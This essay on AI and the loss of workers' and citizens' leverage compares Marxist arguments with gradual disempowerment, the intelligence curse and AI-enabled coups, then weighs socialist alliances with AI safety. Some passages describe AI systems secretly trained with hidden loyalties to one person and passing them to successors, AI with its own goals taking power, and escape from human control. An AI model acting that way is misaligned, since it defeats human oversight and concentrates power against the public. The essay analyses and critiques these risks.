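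Winning power before full automation wouldn't settle the matter either, because a socialist government with fully automated production wouldn't need its people's labour any more than private owners would. In 1962, workers at a locomotive factory in the Soviet city of Novocherkassk went on strike over pay and food prices. Soldiers shot and killed more than twenty people, though one general, Matvei Shaposhnikov, refused to send his tanks against the crowd. The factory was already publicly owned, and what protection the workers had came from their ability to stop production and from officers who could refuse orders. Socialists who take over fully automated machines will have to divide control of them among enough people that no government can run them alone.

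## How do non-Marxist accounts of AI disempowerment differ?

Several non-Marxist researchers have also asked what would protect people whose work nobody needs. They argue that governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need them, and that advanced AI could change that. They usually write about humanity or ordinary people rather than the working class, and most want to preserve markets and liberal democracy.

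### Gradual disempowerment

Many warnings about AI describe a machine that suddenly seizes control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control slowly, without any AI system rebelling. Firms and governments would replace people with AI in one role after another, each time for an understandable reason, until people could no longer influence what happened.

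In this account, people keep society responsive to them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. They also influence it without planning to, because the economy, culture and the state all run on human work and judgement. For example, cafés try to sell coffee that suits their customers because those customers have money to spend, which most of them earned by working. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than votes and boycotts, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

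AI would weaken people's influence as both workers and consumers. Unions would lose leverage once employers could replace their members with machines, as the Marxist argument also holds, and consumers would have less to spend. AI systems would also begin to choose suppliers, investments and staff, and a company that insisted on checking every choice would fall behind one that didn't. People might stay rich and still lose their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get basic necessities. Without anyone intending harm, a household that can pay $200 a month for electricity would go without if a data centre could earn $300 from the same power.

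Kulveit and colleagues sketch one path, based on economic simulations, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers on this path would have less time than the last ten workers at the automated port described earlier, who kept their leverage until a machine could clear the ships.

The argument about culture treats ideas as spreading from person to person. Harmful ideas have been limited because a movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading while the people living under it suffered. The main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models adopt the character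 with little prompting. This is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, since Sydney spread because people found it fascinating.

The point about culture is still useful to Marxists. In Gramsci's account, a ruling class governs partly by shaping common sense. It has had to do this through teachers, priests and journalists, who sometimes change sides. A chatbot that talks to millions of people every day would give its owner a more dependable way to shape opinion.

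States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to share power, much as Silver argues about governments preparing for war. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less reason to share power. It might also let AI draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow.

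The economy, the state and culture can damage one another, which can make it harder to use the state to correct the economy, or culture to correct the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Even a well-meant correction can backfire. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the government while it no longer depends on them.

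Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, for instance by tracking the share of major business decisions that AI makes. They also suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own and decide, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits to work only for a while, since countries that adopt them may lose ground to countries that don't, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the loss of human influence. Their case is strongest where it describes separate pressures that already exist, and they give much less evidence that these pressures will combine into a permanent loss of control.

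### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about money. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. AGI would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

Suppose a government spends $60,000 on a student's education, which raises the student's lifetime earnings by $400,000. If it taxes those earnings at 30%, it gets back $120,000. If competition from AI cuts the gain to $200,000, the government only breaks even. If the gain falls to $100,000, it loses $30,000 on every student. The government would therefore lose its financial reason to fund schools even though education still raised people's pay.

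Governments don't spend money only for a financial return. They spend heavily on pensions for people who will never pay most of the money back, which fits Drago and Laine's second reason better than their first. A government that lost its financial motive to fund schools might keep funding them as long as parents could vote it out.

Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then lay off existing employees, and eventually replace managers. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers resembles the first stage, though its cause is still disputed. In the last stage, AI companies would collect payments from every business that used their systems, as a landlord collects rent.

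Drago and Laine want to prevent this by building technology that protects the world from AI disasters, spreading AI widely and strengthening democracy. They hope that tools that help people work, instead of replacing them, will give societies several extra years to prepare. In 2025 they calculated that AI would take almost seven years to be able to do tasks that take a person a month, with 80% reliability. They used METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every seven months. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, it would take about three and a half years.

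### Did oil make governments neglect their people?

The "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from such a resource instead of from taxing its citizens' work. According to the theory, a government that doesn't depend on taxing its people will neglect them. Some evidence supports this, but it is much disputed.

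Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion and where almost three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The example is weak because unmined minerals bring in no income, and colonial rule and years of war would have kept the country poor in any case.

Their comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is much better. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

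Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan faced one in the southern province of Dhofar, where Marxist-led guerrillas fought the government until the mid-1970s. He built schools and clinics partly to keep people from joining the rebels, even though his government hardly needed their taxes.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people after AGI. A ruler could return to repression once the danger passed, which is the commitment problem again, and AI would make rebels easier to find and defeat. Oman kept spending for decades after the rebellion, so rulers don't always take such gains back as soon as they can. But Oman's rulers still needed Omanis as soldiers and officials.

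Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing countries with each other could mislead, because oil states may differ from others in many ways. They compared countries with their own pasts, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm appears only from about the end of the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the money, and governments began to receive far more of it when they took over their oil industries.

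If Andersen and Ross are right, oil freed rulers from depending on their citizens only once the rulers controlled the income from it. This supports the Marxist view that ownership matters, but it should also worry socialists, because nationalisation gave those rulers their independence.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate because heavy dependence on oil may be a result of bad government as well as a cause. Bad government can keep the rest of the economy small, which makes a country look more dependent on the same oil income. A country that earns $5 billion from oil looks highly dependent on it if its whole economy is worth $10 billion, but hardly dependent if its economy is worth $100 billion.

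Norway is the best-known exception. Its public oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. They credit good government and quote a Norwegian economist who stresses that the country already had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press when it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

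Norway's unions were strong too, and its government relied on Norwegians' work throughout. Oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, but it has never been able to manage without its workers.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make the resource curse stronger or weaker. Oil states expect to run out of oil, which gives them a reason to educate their people for other work, and they still need human soldiers. Neither would hold for a state with AGI. But a rival can't copy an oil field, while it can often train a similar AI model. Competition might keep AI companies' profits low, though the owners of scarce chips, land and power stations could collect the profits instead.

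### When money can buy talent

Laine had already set out part of this argument in a December 2024 essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which *The Intelligence Curse* reworks as "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition". Laine thinks money will matter more after AGI, while some people in the AI industry expect it to stop mattering because everything will be plentiful.

Today, an investor with a billion dollars can't simply buy a scientific breakthrough. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care too much about their own projects to work on someone else's. AI would remove these obstacles, because once one system is an excellent researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies of it on whatever problem they choose. People who start with only their ability would lose the usual ways to become powerful, such as founding a company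 or making a discovery. Laine imagines families whose status goes back to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

This extends the Marxist argument to people whom socialists seldom worry about. Owners depend not only on manual workers but also on scientists, managers and entrepreneurs, who are often the hardest to replace. Marx thought that a ruling class grew more stable when it absorbed the ablest people from the classes below. This gives socialists a reason to care whether clever people can still get rich, though they may not care much, since a few individuals changing places leaves the class system as it was. Owners who no longer needed to absorb able people would leave many of them outside with good reason for resentment, but under full automation these people would have no scarce skill to withhold.

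Early wealth may not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. *Keeping capital is the challenge*, an online essay, warns investors that they could lose control of their investments even if AI never turns against humanity. Laine is probably right that capital as a whole would gain power over labour, but today's shareholders may not be the ones who benefit.

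Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this reasoning. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes him as saying that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". According to Longport, Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that democracy rests on the idea that the economy needs the whole population, and predicts personal fortunes of over a trillion dollars. It compares them with John D. Rockefeller's, which equaled about 2% of American output. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's forecast that AI could be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues.

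Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with socialists that ordinary people's power depends on their being useful, and he expects his industry to make them less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that he is uneasy about how much power AI companies have gained "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. A founder with $50 billion would give away $40 billion, which could do a great deal of good. But the founder would choose who received it, and the recipients would gain no leverage to demand more.

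### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study a quicker way people could lose power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Coup plotters have always needed many others to help them. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the unit had consisted of machines that obeyed the plotters, the coup might have succeeded.

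Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve that person, and those systems might pass the hidden loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a small group could have sole access to a model far more capable than everyone else's, and use huge numbers of copies for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

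They propose that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, and that military systems should obey the law rather than any one commander. They also want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and companies to share their most powerful systems with several institutions that can watch one another.

This danger could arrive well before full automation. A country may have 100 million workers, while a coup may need help from only a few tens of thousands of soldiers and officials. If machines replaced those people first, everyone else could still stop work, as German workers did in 1920. As long as production needs people, a general strike is one of the strongest defences against a coup, and unions are better placed than AI companies to organise one.

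The winners of an AI-enabled coup might not keep power for long. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, because they couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. A system with goals of its own could then take power from them.

### Would people let this happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would give up power so quietly. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. In their account, one loss of influence leads to another with little resistance. Jedlička points out that people also notice what is happening to their society, argue about it and organise. In this view, technology creates possibilities, but people decide whether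 to pursue them.

Jedlička thinks the greatest upheaval may come before AGI, because people will act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AGI is near could set off strikes, new political movements or a government takeover of the AI industry. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

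Marxists should welcome the attention to conflict. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe many ways to intervene and explain why people might fail to coordinate. But they treat politics mainly as something AI will weaken, and say little about who might fight back or with what leverage.

The expectation of automation can also hurt workers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and students will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people less useful before AI can do the work. Even so, Jedlička is probably right that many people will resist.

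### How the accounts compare

| | Marxist leverage argument | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse | AI-enabled coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses power? | Workers, then everyone who owns no capital | Nearly all people | Ordinary people | Everyone outside a small group |
| Who gains it? | Owners of the machines | AI-run firms and institutions | AI companies, states and the already rich | A ruler or the head of a company |
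| Do owners also lose control? | Not necessarily | Probably, in the end | Possibly, much later | Most do, and the winner might |
| Does alignment help? | It makes machines obey their owners | It is not enough | Yes, especially if AI serves individual users | Only if AI obeys the law rather than one leader |
| What is the remedy? | Common ownership before full automation | Limits on AI and stronger democratic control | Safety technology, widely shared AI and democracy | Legal rules, outside checks and divided control |

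The biggest disagreement is over whether the owners stay in control. In the Marxist argument, they can dismiss their workers and still decide what the machines do. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to take that choice away. Suppose an owner tells a company's AI managers to give up a profitable but harmful product. The managers obey, but the company shrinks as a less scrupulous rival makes the product and takes the business.

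Marx thought competition forced capitalists to behave as they did, whatever their personal wishes. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without his theory of value, and their worst case is close to the capitalism without humans that Kjøsen considers. Owners today can still sell their companies or push for laws that bind their rivals too. How much of this freedom would survive depends on whether owners can understand what their AI systems are doing.

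Alignment means something different in each account because AI systems can serve different people. A perfectly aligned system would do what a factory owner or a general wanted. This would prevent a machine revolt, but it would also make it easier for the owner or general to do without workers or soldiers who might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that a whole economy can drift away from what people want even if every AI system in it follows instructions.

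Drago and Laine want to align AI to individual users. Each person would have an agent that knew their judgement and taste, worked on their behalf and earned them an income. This might work while people still know things that AI doesn't. After that, anyone could rent an equally good agent, and competition would push its earnings down towards the cost of the chips it runs on. If an agent earns $10 a day and its chips cost $9 to rent, the user keeps $1 and the owner of the chips gets $9. A company with a million chips would still receive a million times as much as a household with one. Giving everyone an AI agent would therefore do little for equality unless people also owned the chips.

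### Would a socialist state need its citizens?

Non-Marxist accounts also give people reason to fear a socialist state with AGI, because it too could do without their work. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about redistribution fully applies to such a state, since it would control everyone's income if it owned all the machines.

Drago and Laine make a similar point using Soviet history. Lenin expected the workers' state to wither away once it had defeated the old ruling class. They argue that the state instead had no reason to wither away, and that the concentration of power let Stalin carry out some of the most brutal policies in history.

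Stalin's government depended on peasants' labour for grain, yet it took so much of the grain that millions starved in 1932–33. American slave-owners also depended on the people they enslaved. The powerful can often take the work they need by force, so people gain leverage only when they can refuse to work and survive the consequences. The Civil War gave enslaved people a chance to withhold their work. Hundreds of thousands escaped from the plantations, many of them to the Union army, in what the historian W. E. B. Du Bois called a general strike.

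Marxists understand this better than Drago and Laine, who sometimes write as if being productive were enough to make governments treat people well. But a socialist state that owns every workplace can punish refusal more easily than a private employer can, because a dissident has nowhere else to earn a living. Trotsky wrote from exile in 1936 that under such an employer, the old rule "who does not work shall not eat" had become "who does not obey shall not eat".

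Public officials may want to stay in office, which gives them a reason to silence critics even if they have no profits to protect. This weakens one reply socialists could make, that officials without a profit motive would have no reason to mistreat anyone. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt wanted power in a country that had long since expropriated its capitalists. Workers' councils are a more promising answer, though their strength has also come from the workplace. The soviets of 1905 grew out of strikes, and a council of people with no production to stop would need some other way to make officials listen.

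One possibility is to give a different elected body control of each of the power supply, the chips and the armed machines, so that each body would need the others' cooperation to run the country, as owners once needed the cooperation of workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly propose that several institutions share access to powerful AI. The elected bodies might still collude against the public, so this would be a weaker protection than the strike was.

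Spreading private ownership wouldn't solve the problem either. If everyone owned chips and an AI agent, they would rely on the state's courts and police to protect that property, and an automated state wouldn't need small owners any more than it would need workers. Socialists and liberals would both have to find a way to make a government accountable to people whose work it doesn't need.

### Does it matter who owns the machines now?

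Many Marxists would say that these accounts hide the real problem, which is class rule. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose influence simply because individuals and institutions follow their "local incentives". But firms face these incentives because they must make a profit for their owners. Writing about the disempowerment of humanity can suggest that everyone is losing power together, when some people are currently gaining a great deal of it.

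*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* has the same weakness, although its author, the economist Pascal Stiefenhofer, cites Marx and mentions public ownership as a possible remedy. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes a "power shift" index, which is the share of all income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital:

power shift = (income of AGI labour + income of AGI-owned capital) / total income

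The index runs from zero to one, and a higher number is supposed to mean that people have less economic power. But if a company owns the AGI, its shareholders get the income. An index of 0.8 could describe a country where ten people own all the AGI or one where everyone owns an equal share. Stiefenhofer recognizes that ownership matters and warns about concentrated wealth, but the index can't measure how ownership is distributed.

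The index also behaves oddly in the first of Stiefenhofer's models, which uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard equation for output. Each input receives a fixed share of income, set by its exponent in the equation. If the exponents are 0.5 for human labour, 0.2 for human-owned capital, 0.1 for AGI labour and 0.2 for AGI-owned capital, the index is 0.3. Doubling the amount of AGI labour raises output by about 7% but leaves the index at 0.3. In this model, power shifts only if a change in technology alters the exponents. In another of the models, production needs every input in a fixed proportion, so AGI can't replace people at all, as at the port where every task was indispensable. Whether AGI takes power from people therefore depends largely on how easily the modeller assumes it can replace them.

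Ownership also affects what kind of AI companies build. Drago and Laine urge entrepreneurs to make tools that help people instead of replacing them. In one of their own examples, an AI system that costs $10,000 a year saves an employer at least 80% of the cost of a junior employee, which implies that the employee costs about $50,000 and the saving is $40,000. A tool that made the same employee 20% more productive would be worth roughly $10,000 a year to the employer. A profit-seeking employer will usually pay more for the replacement, so a developer will usually earn more by building it. Workers who owned the firm might choose the tool and accept lower profits to keep their jobs.

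Drago and Laine's proposed ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards leaves a similar gap. It would keep people legally in charge and might delay the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but one person could still own a million AI systems.

Non-Marxist writers are concerned about concentrated ownership and want many people to acquire a stake in AI. They reject central control because they think governments abuse it. But they don't convincingly explain how ordinary people would get the chips and data from companies that have strong reasons to keep them. Marxists have thought about this problem for much longer, and their usual answer is that people must organise and take the chips and data while production still needs their work.

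Common ownership would not remove every pressure to automate. Drago and Laine cite research on how rivalry between states shapes the societies inside them. Bronze was scarce, so small groups of warriors with chariots could dominate those who had none. Iron was more plentiful, and rulers who wanted large armies of foot soldiers had to arm ordinary men. Economic inequality also fell. Rulers who can win wars with machines will need ordinary people less, whatever economic system they run. Socialist states have been military rivals too, as when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. A country that kept human soldiers to protect its democracy might fear a neighbour that didn't, so it would need an agreement with that neighbour as well as common ownership at home.

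Marxist and non-Marxist remedies address different dangers. Military AI that obeyed the law could stop a general from seizing power, but it would also protect an owner who had lawfully stopped paying everyone else. Public ownership would deal with that owner, but it would leave people defenceless against a government whose machines would obey any order.

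## Are socialists natural allies of the AI safety movement?

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Many of them fear that a very capable system could escape human control and kill everyone. Socialists who accept the argument about leverage fear that AI will obey its owners and leave everyone else powerless. Both fears are reasons to stop companies from building AGI soon, but the two groups may disagree about when, if ever, building it would be acceptable.

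### Why might they work together?

The journalist Garrison Lovely has been making the case to socialists for several years. His January 2024 Jacobin essay *Can Humanity Survive AI?* described a quarrel between people who feared extinction and those who worried about the harm AI was already doing. While they argued, the industry kept spending most of its money on more powerful systems. The essay also reported that Marc Andreessen, a billionaire technology investor, believed slowing AI down would cause deaths and so amount to murder.

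Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes the four groups into which Lovely now divides the AI debate. Worriers, who include the safety movement, think AGI is possible and dangerous. Critics doubt that anyone can build it, and accelerationists want it as fast as possible. Lovely belongs to the fourth group, the reformers, who blame competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability for both AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes. Competition might lead a company to release a chatbot that encourages teenagers to kill themselves, and later to release a far more dangerous system.

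Unions have reasons to join early. Amazon workers have accused the company of using algorithmic management to watch and suppress union organising, according to Jacobin's extract from the book. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers, over 40% expected to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI and is now a leading figure in the safety movement, told Lovely that chief executives would automate jobs as fast as they could.

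Both movements also think competition keeps any one company from slowing down on its own. A company that spends six more months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, but no leading laboratory paused. The signatories could not make refusing expensive for the laboratories, as unions sometimes can. In return, safety researchers can tell unions what AI systems can do without help, and therefore which strikers an employer might soon replace.

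Many socialists and AI safety advocates want somebody other than shareholders to control AI. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), by Peter Dorman, proposes purpose trusts, which would run AI for a stated public aim instead of for profit. Several trusts could pursue different aims at once. OpenAI's founders tried something similar when they put the company under a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity, but the board dismissed Sam Altman and could not keep him out. A trust would need people willing to defend its purpose against anyone hoping to get rich by ignoring it. Organised workers might defend it, although OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

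Delay is also worth more to workers than to most other people, because it gives them longer to use their leverage before full automation.

### Could anger at automation win a ban?

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose the most ambitious version of this alliance. They respond to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that preventing small AI accidents could make a catastrophe more likely, because the public may not support a ban on dangerous research until something goes badly wrong. On this view, campaigners might do better to let accidents happen and use them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would expose people to serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They add that a useful accident may never come, since a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to take control.

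They would use job losses instead. A company can dismiss an accident as a technical fault that it has now fixed, but it can't easily dismiss mass unemployment that way. Unions have far more members than safety groups, and more experience of organising across borders. Small businesses might join too if AI threatened to bankrupt them. Sterri and Skjelbred think such a coalition could win an international ban on research into the most advanced AI models. Most of its members would join to protect their livelihoods, but the ban would also protect everyone from extinction.

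The plan needs a sudden shock. If jobs disappear slowly, new ones may replace some of them, politicians can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, it might make sense to support faster automation and to oppose labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income, which would soften the shock.

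Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is "ethically dubious". They defend it by arguing that people usually accept automation as a legitimate way to harm workers, since it has made nearly everyone richer in the long run. But a campaigner who follows this plan needs the workers to suffer, because people who quickly found good jobs would not join the revolt. An employer who installs a machine has no such need, and may be glad if the former workers find something better. The comparison with ordinary automation is therefore a much weaker defence than they suggest.

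Sterri and Skjelbred also consider practical objections. Unemployment could make more skilled people willing to use AI for terrorism, bring to power authoritarians who refuse to cooperate on a ban, or increase the risk of war. They reply that slowing automation has dangers too. If governments banned only the use of powerful AI, investors could keep funding research, wait for the ban to fail, and then release much stronger systems all at once.

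The strategy would also require secrecy, because workers would be unlikely to trust campaigners who had helped to put them out of work. Some people in the safety movement would have to speed up automation while others, apparently separate, organised the workers who lost their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether this could stay secret, but they have published the idea in a journal, where unions could read it.

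AI might become dangerous before it causes enough unemployment to start a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need huge investments and must sell products along the way to show that AI can make a profit. The evidence from 2026 counts against their answer. AI agents can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss in their payroll study. Investors have been willing to fund AI years before it replaces most workers.

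The plan also uses up the power it relies on. Suppose automation makes the remaining workers angrier, so more of them would join a strike for a ban.

| Stage | Work that machines do | Remaining workers who would strike | Share of all work they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Late | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| Full automation | 100% | None left | 0% |

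In this example, workers' power peaks around the middle and then falls, even though almost everyone is furious. Nobody living through it could be sure where the peak was, so a campaigner who waited for more anger could easily wait too long. One who had helped to defeat a basic income would also have left people less able to afford a long strike. Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites as an example of anger at machines turning into revolt. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death.

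These objections apply to only part of the proposal. Safety campaigners could still support workers who are already angry about AI and help them win protection, without deliberately making anyone's life worse.

### Would obedient AI make things worse for workers?

Much technical safety research concerns alignment, or making AI do what its developers or users intend. If the user is an employer, fully solving alignment would produce what Jacobin calls "tireless, pliant, cheap workers". Butterick makes a similar objection about politics, expecting AI to wear down liberal democracy by concentrating capital even if it works as intended and nobody uses it maliciously.

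Alignment research may also bring full automation closer. Sterri and Skjelbred give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. It began partly as safety research, and it helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Employers won't give a long job to a system that often ignores instructions. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step job without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Until agents are reliable enough, employers need people to correct the mistakes, and those people can strike.

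Safety researchers can reasonably reply that if AI kills everyone, it won't matter who owned it. A socialist government would also need its machines to follow instructions, so alignment is necessary for any future in which people use AGI safely. Suppose a socialist thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will kill everyone and a 60% chance that it will leave owners permanently in charge. If research cut the risk of extinction to 5%, and owners still kept power in two-thirds of the cases where people survived, the chance of permanent rule by owners would rise to about 63%. Most people would accept that exchange, and Marxism gives socialists no reason to refuse it.

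Refusing to support alignment wouldn't preserve workers' leverage for long, because companies will pay to make AI more obedient even if nobody calls that work safety. Socialists can have more influence through the demands they make alongside their support for alignment. They could press for systems that obey the law even when an owner or a general orders them to break it, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose for military AI.

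The law would then have to protect workers. Since June 2025, Canada has barred employers in federally regulated industries, such as railways and banks, from using most kinds of replacement workers during a strike. The ban concerns people, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover software. If such bans were extended to AI, somebody would have to check what the AI systems did during a strike, and unions and safety researchers would work together on that useful technical problem. An employer could still avoid the ban by automating the job before the strike began.

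### Who pays for AI safety?

Socialists often distrust the safety movement because of where its money comes from. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, has funded safety research for years and led an early investment round in Anthropic. Many of the movement's best-known researchers work for the companies whose products they consider dangerous.

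Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction sells AI. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, calls this "doom marketing", since a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. This explains why an executive might talk about extinction in front of investors, but it explains resignations less well. Merchant was writing after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, quit and said that nearly everyone at the leading laboratories saw a real chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Two more researchers soon left, and others who stayed confirmed the fear.

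Socialists also have weak grounds for rejecting a movement because rich people fund it. Engels supported Marx for years with money from his family's cotton business. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The next year its president, Randi Weingarten, still spoke at an event in support of restrictions on the industry.

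Funding could nevertheless affect what the safety movement asks for. A billionaire may be more willing to fund research on AI systems that deceive people than a campaign to take over the companies that own those systems. Socialists can support the research and still judge the movement by whether it addresses ownership.

### Whom would new rules protect?

A licensing system would require companies to get official permission before training or releasing a powerful model. In Duncan's *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), a software engineer argues that a few companies are using fear of AI to lock everybody else out of the technology. Licensing could shut out smaller companies even if its supporters sincerely wanted to make AI safer. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend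 a thousandth.

Safety campaigners reply that governments can exempt small developers. California's proposed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Large companies have also fought many of these rules. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have been among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI.

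The objection has less force for Marxists, because a hundred small firms that each replaced their workers would remove those workers' leverage as thoroughly as one large firm, and competition among them might speed this up. It could also be easier for the public to take over five companies than 500. But the five would be richer and better able to buy political influence, so socialists who supported licensing would want conditions attached, such as public seats on the board.

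Rules that protect jobs could also weaken the coalition, because unions might accept them and leave. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist, says in *The left need sharper AI politics* that the left faces a choice between protecting jobs and taxing the wealth AI creates, and he expects it to choose jobs. The Pacific dockers' bargain over mechanisation, which mainly protected registered members, suggests he may be right.

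A job guarantee would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. A company could keep paying every clerk it employed in 2026 while it trained the systems that safety campaigners fear. The clerks would keep their wages but lose their leverage, since the company could manage without them. The campaigners would therefore lose a powerful ally just when the research became most dangerous. Unions that understood this would ask for limits on what companies may build as well as for jobs.

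### Which measures would preserve workers' leverage?

People use "AI safety" for several very different policies, and the Marxist argument gives them unequal support.

| Measure | What it does | Effect on workers' leverage | Does the argument support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Makes AI more reliable and easier to control | May reduce it by making AI easier to use in place of people | Only alongside changes in who controls AI |
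| Regulation | Requires tests, incident reports or protection for whistleblowers | Little direct effect | Yes, as a source of information and a first step |
| Pause | Stops the training of more capable models for a time | Slows its decline | Yes, if workers use the time to organise |
| Ban | Forbids AGI or superintelligence | Preserves much of it while the ban lasts | Yes, until the public controls the machines |

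A pause on AI training would give workers time to organise, but it would not by itself build unions. If union membership in the United States grew from 9.9% of employees by half a percentage point a year, it would reach only 11.4% after a three-year pause. Employers could also keep replacing people with existing models during the pause.

A ban fits the argument best, because it would prevent full automation, but the two movements would want to lift it at different times. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. If researchers solved alignment and the public approved, private owners could then have AI workers that obeyed them. A socialist would want to keep the ban until the public owned the machines and no small group could run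 them alone.

Some Marxists wouldn't want a ban even then. The Socialist Equality Party hopes to use AI to free people from work, which a permanent ban would prevent. The leverage argument supports the ban as a way to ensure that common ownership comes before full automation.

### What have unions and safety groups done together?

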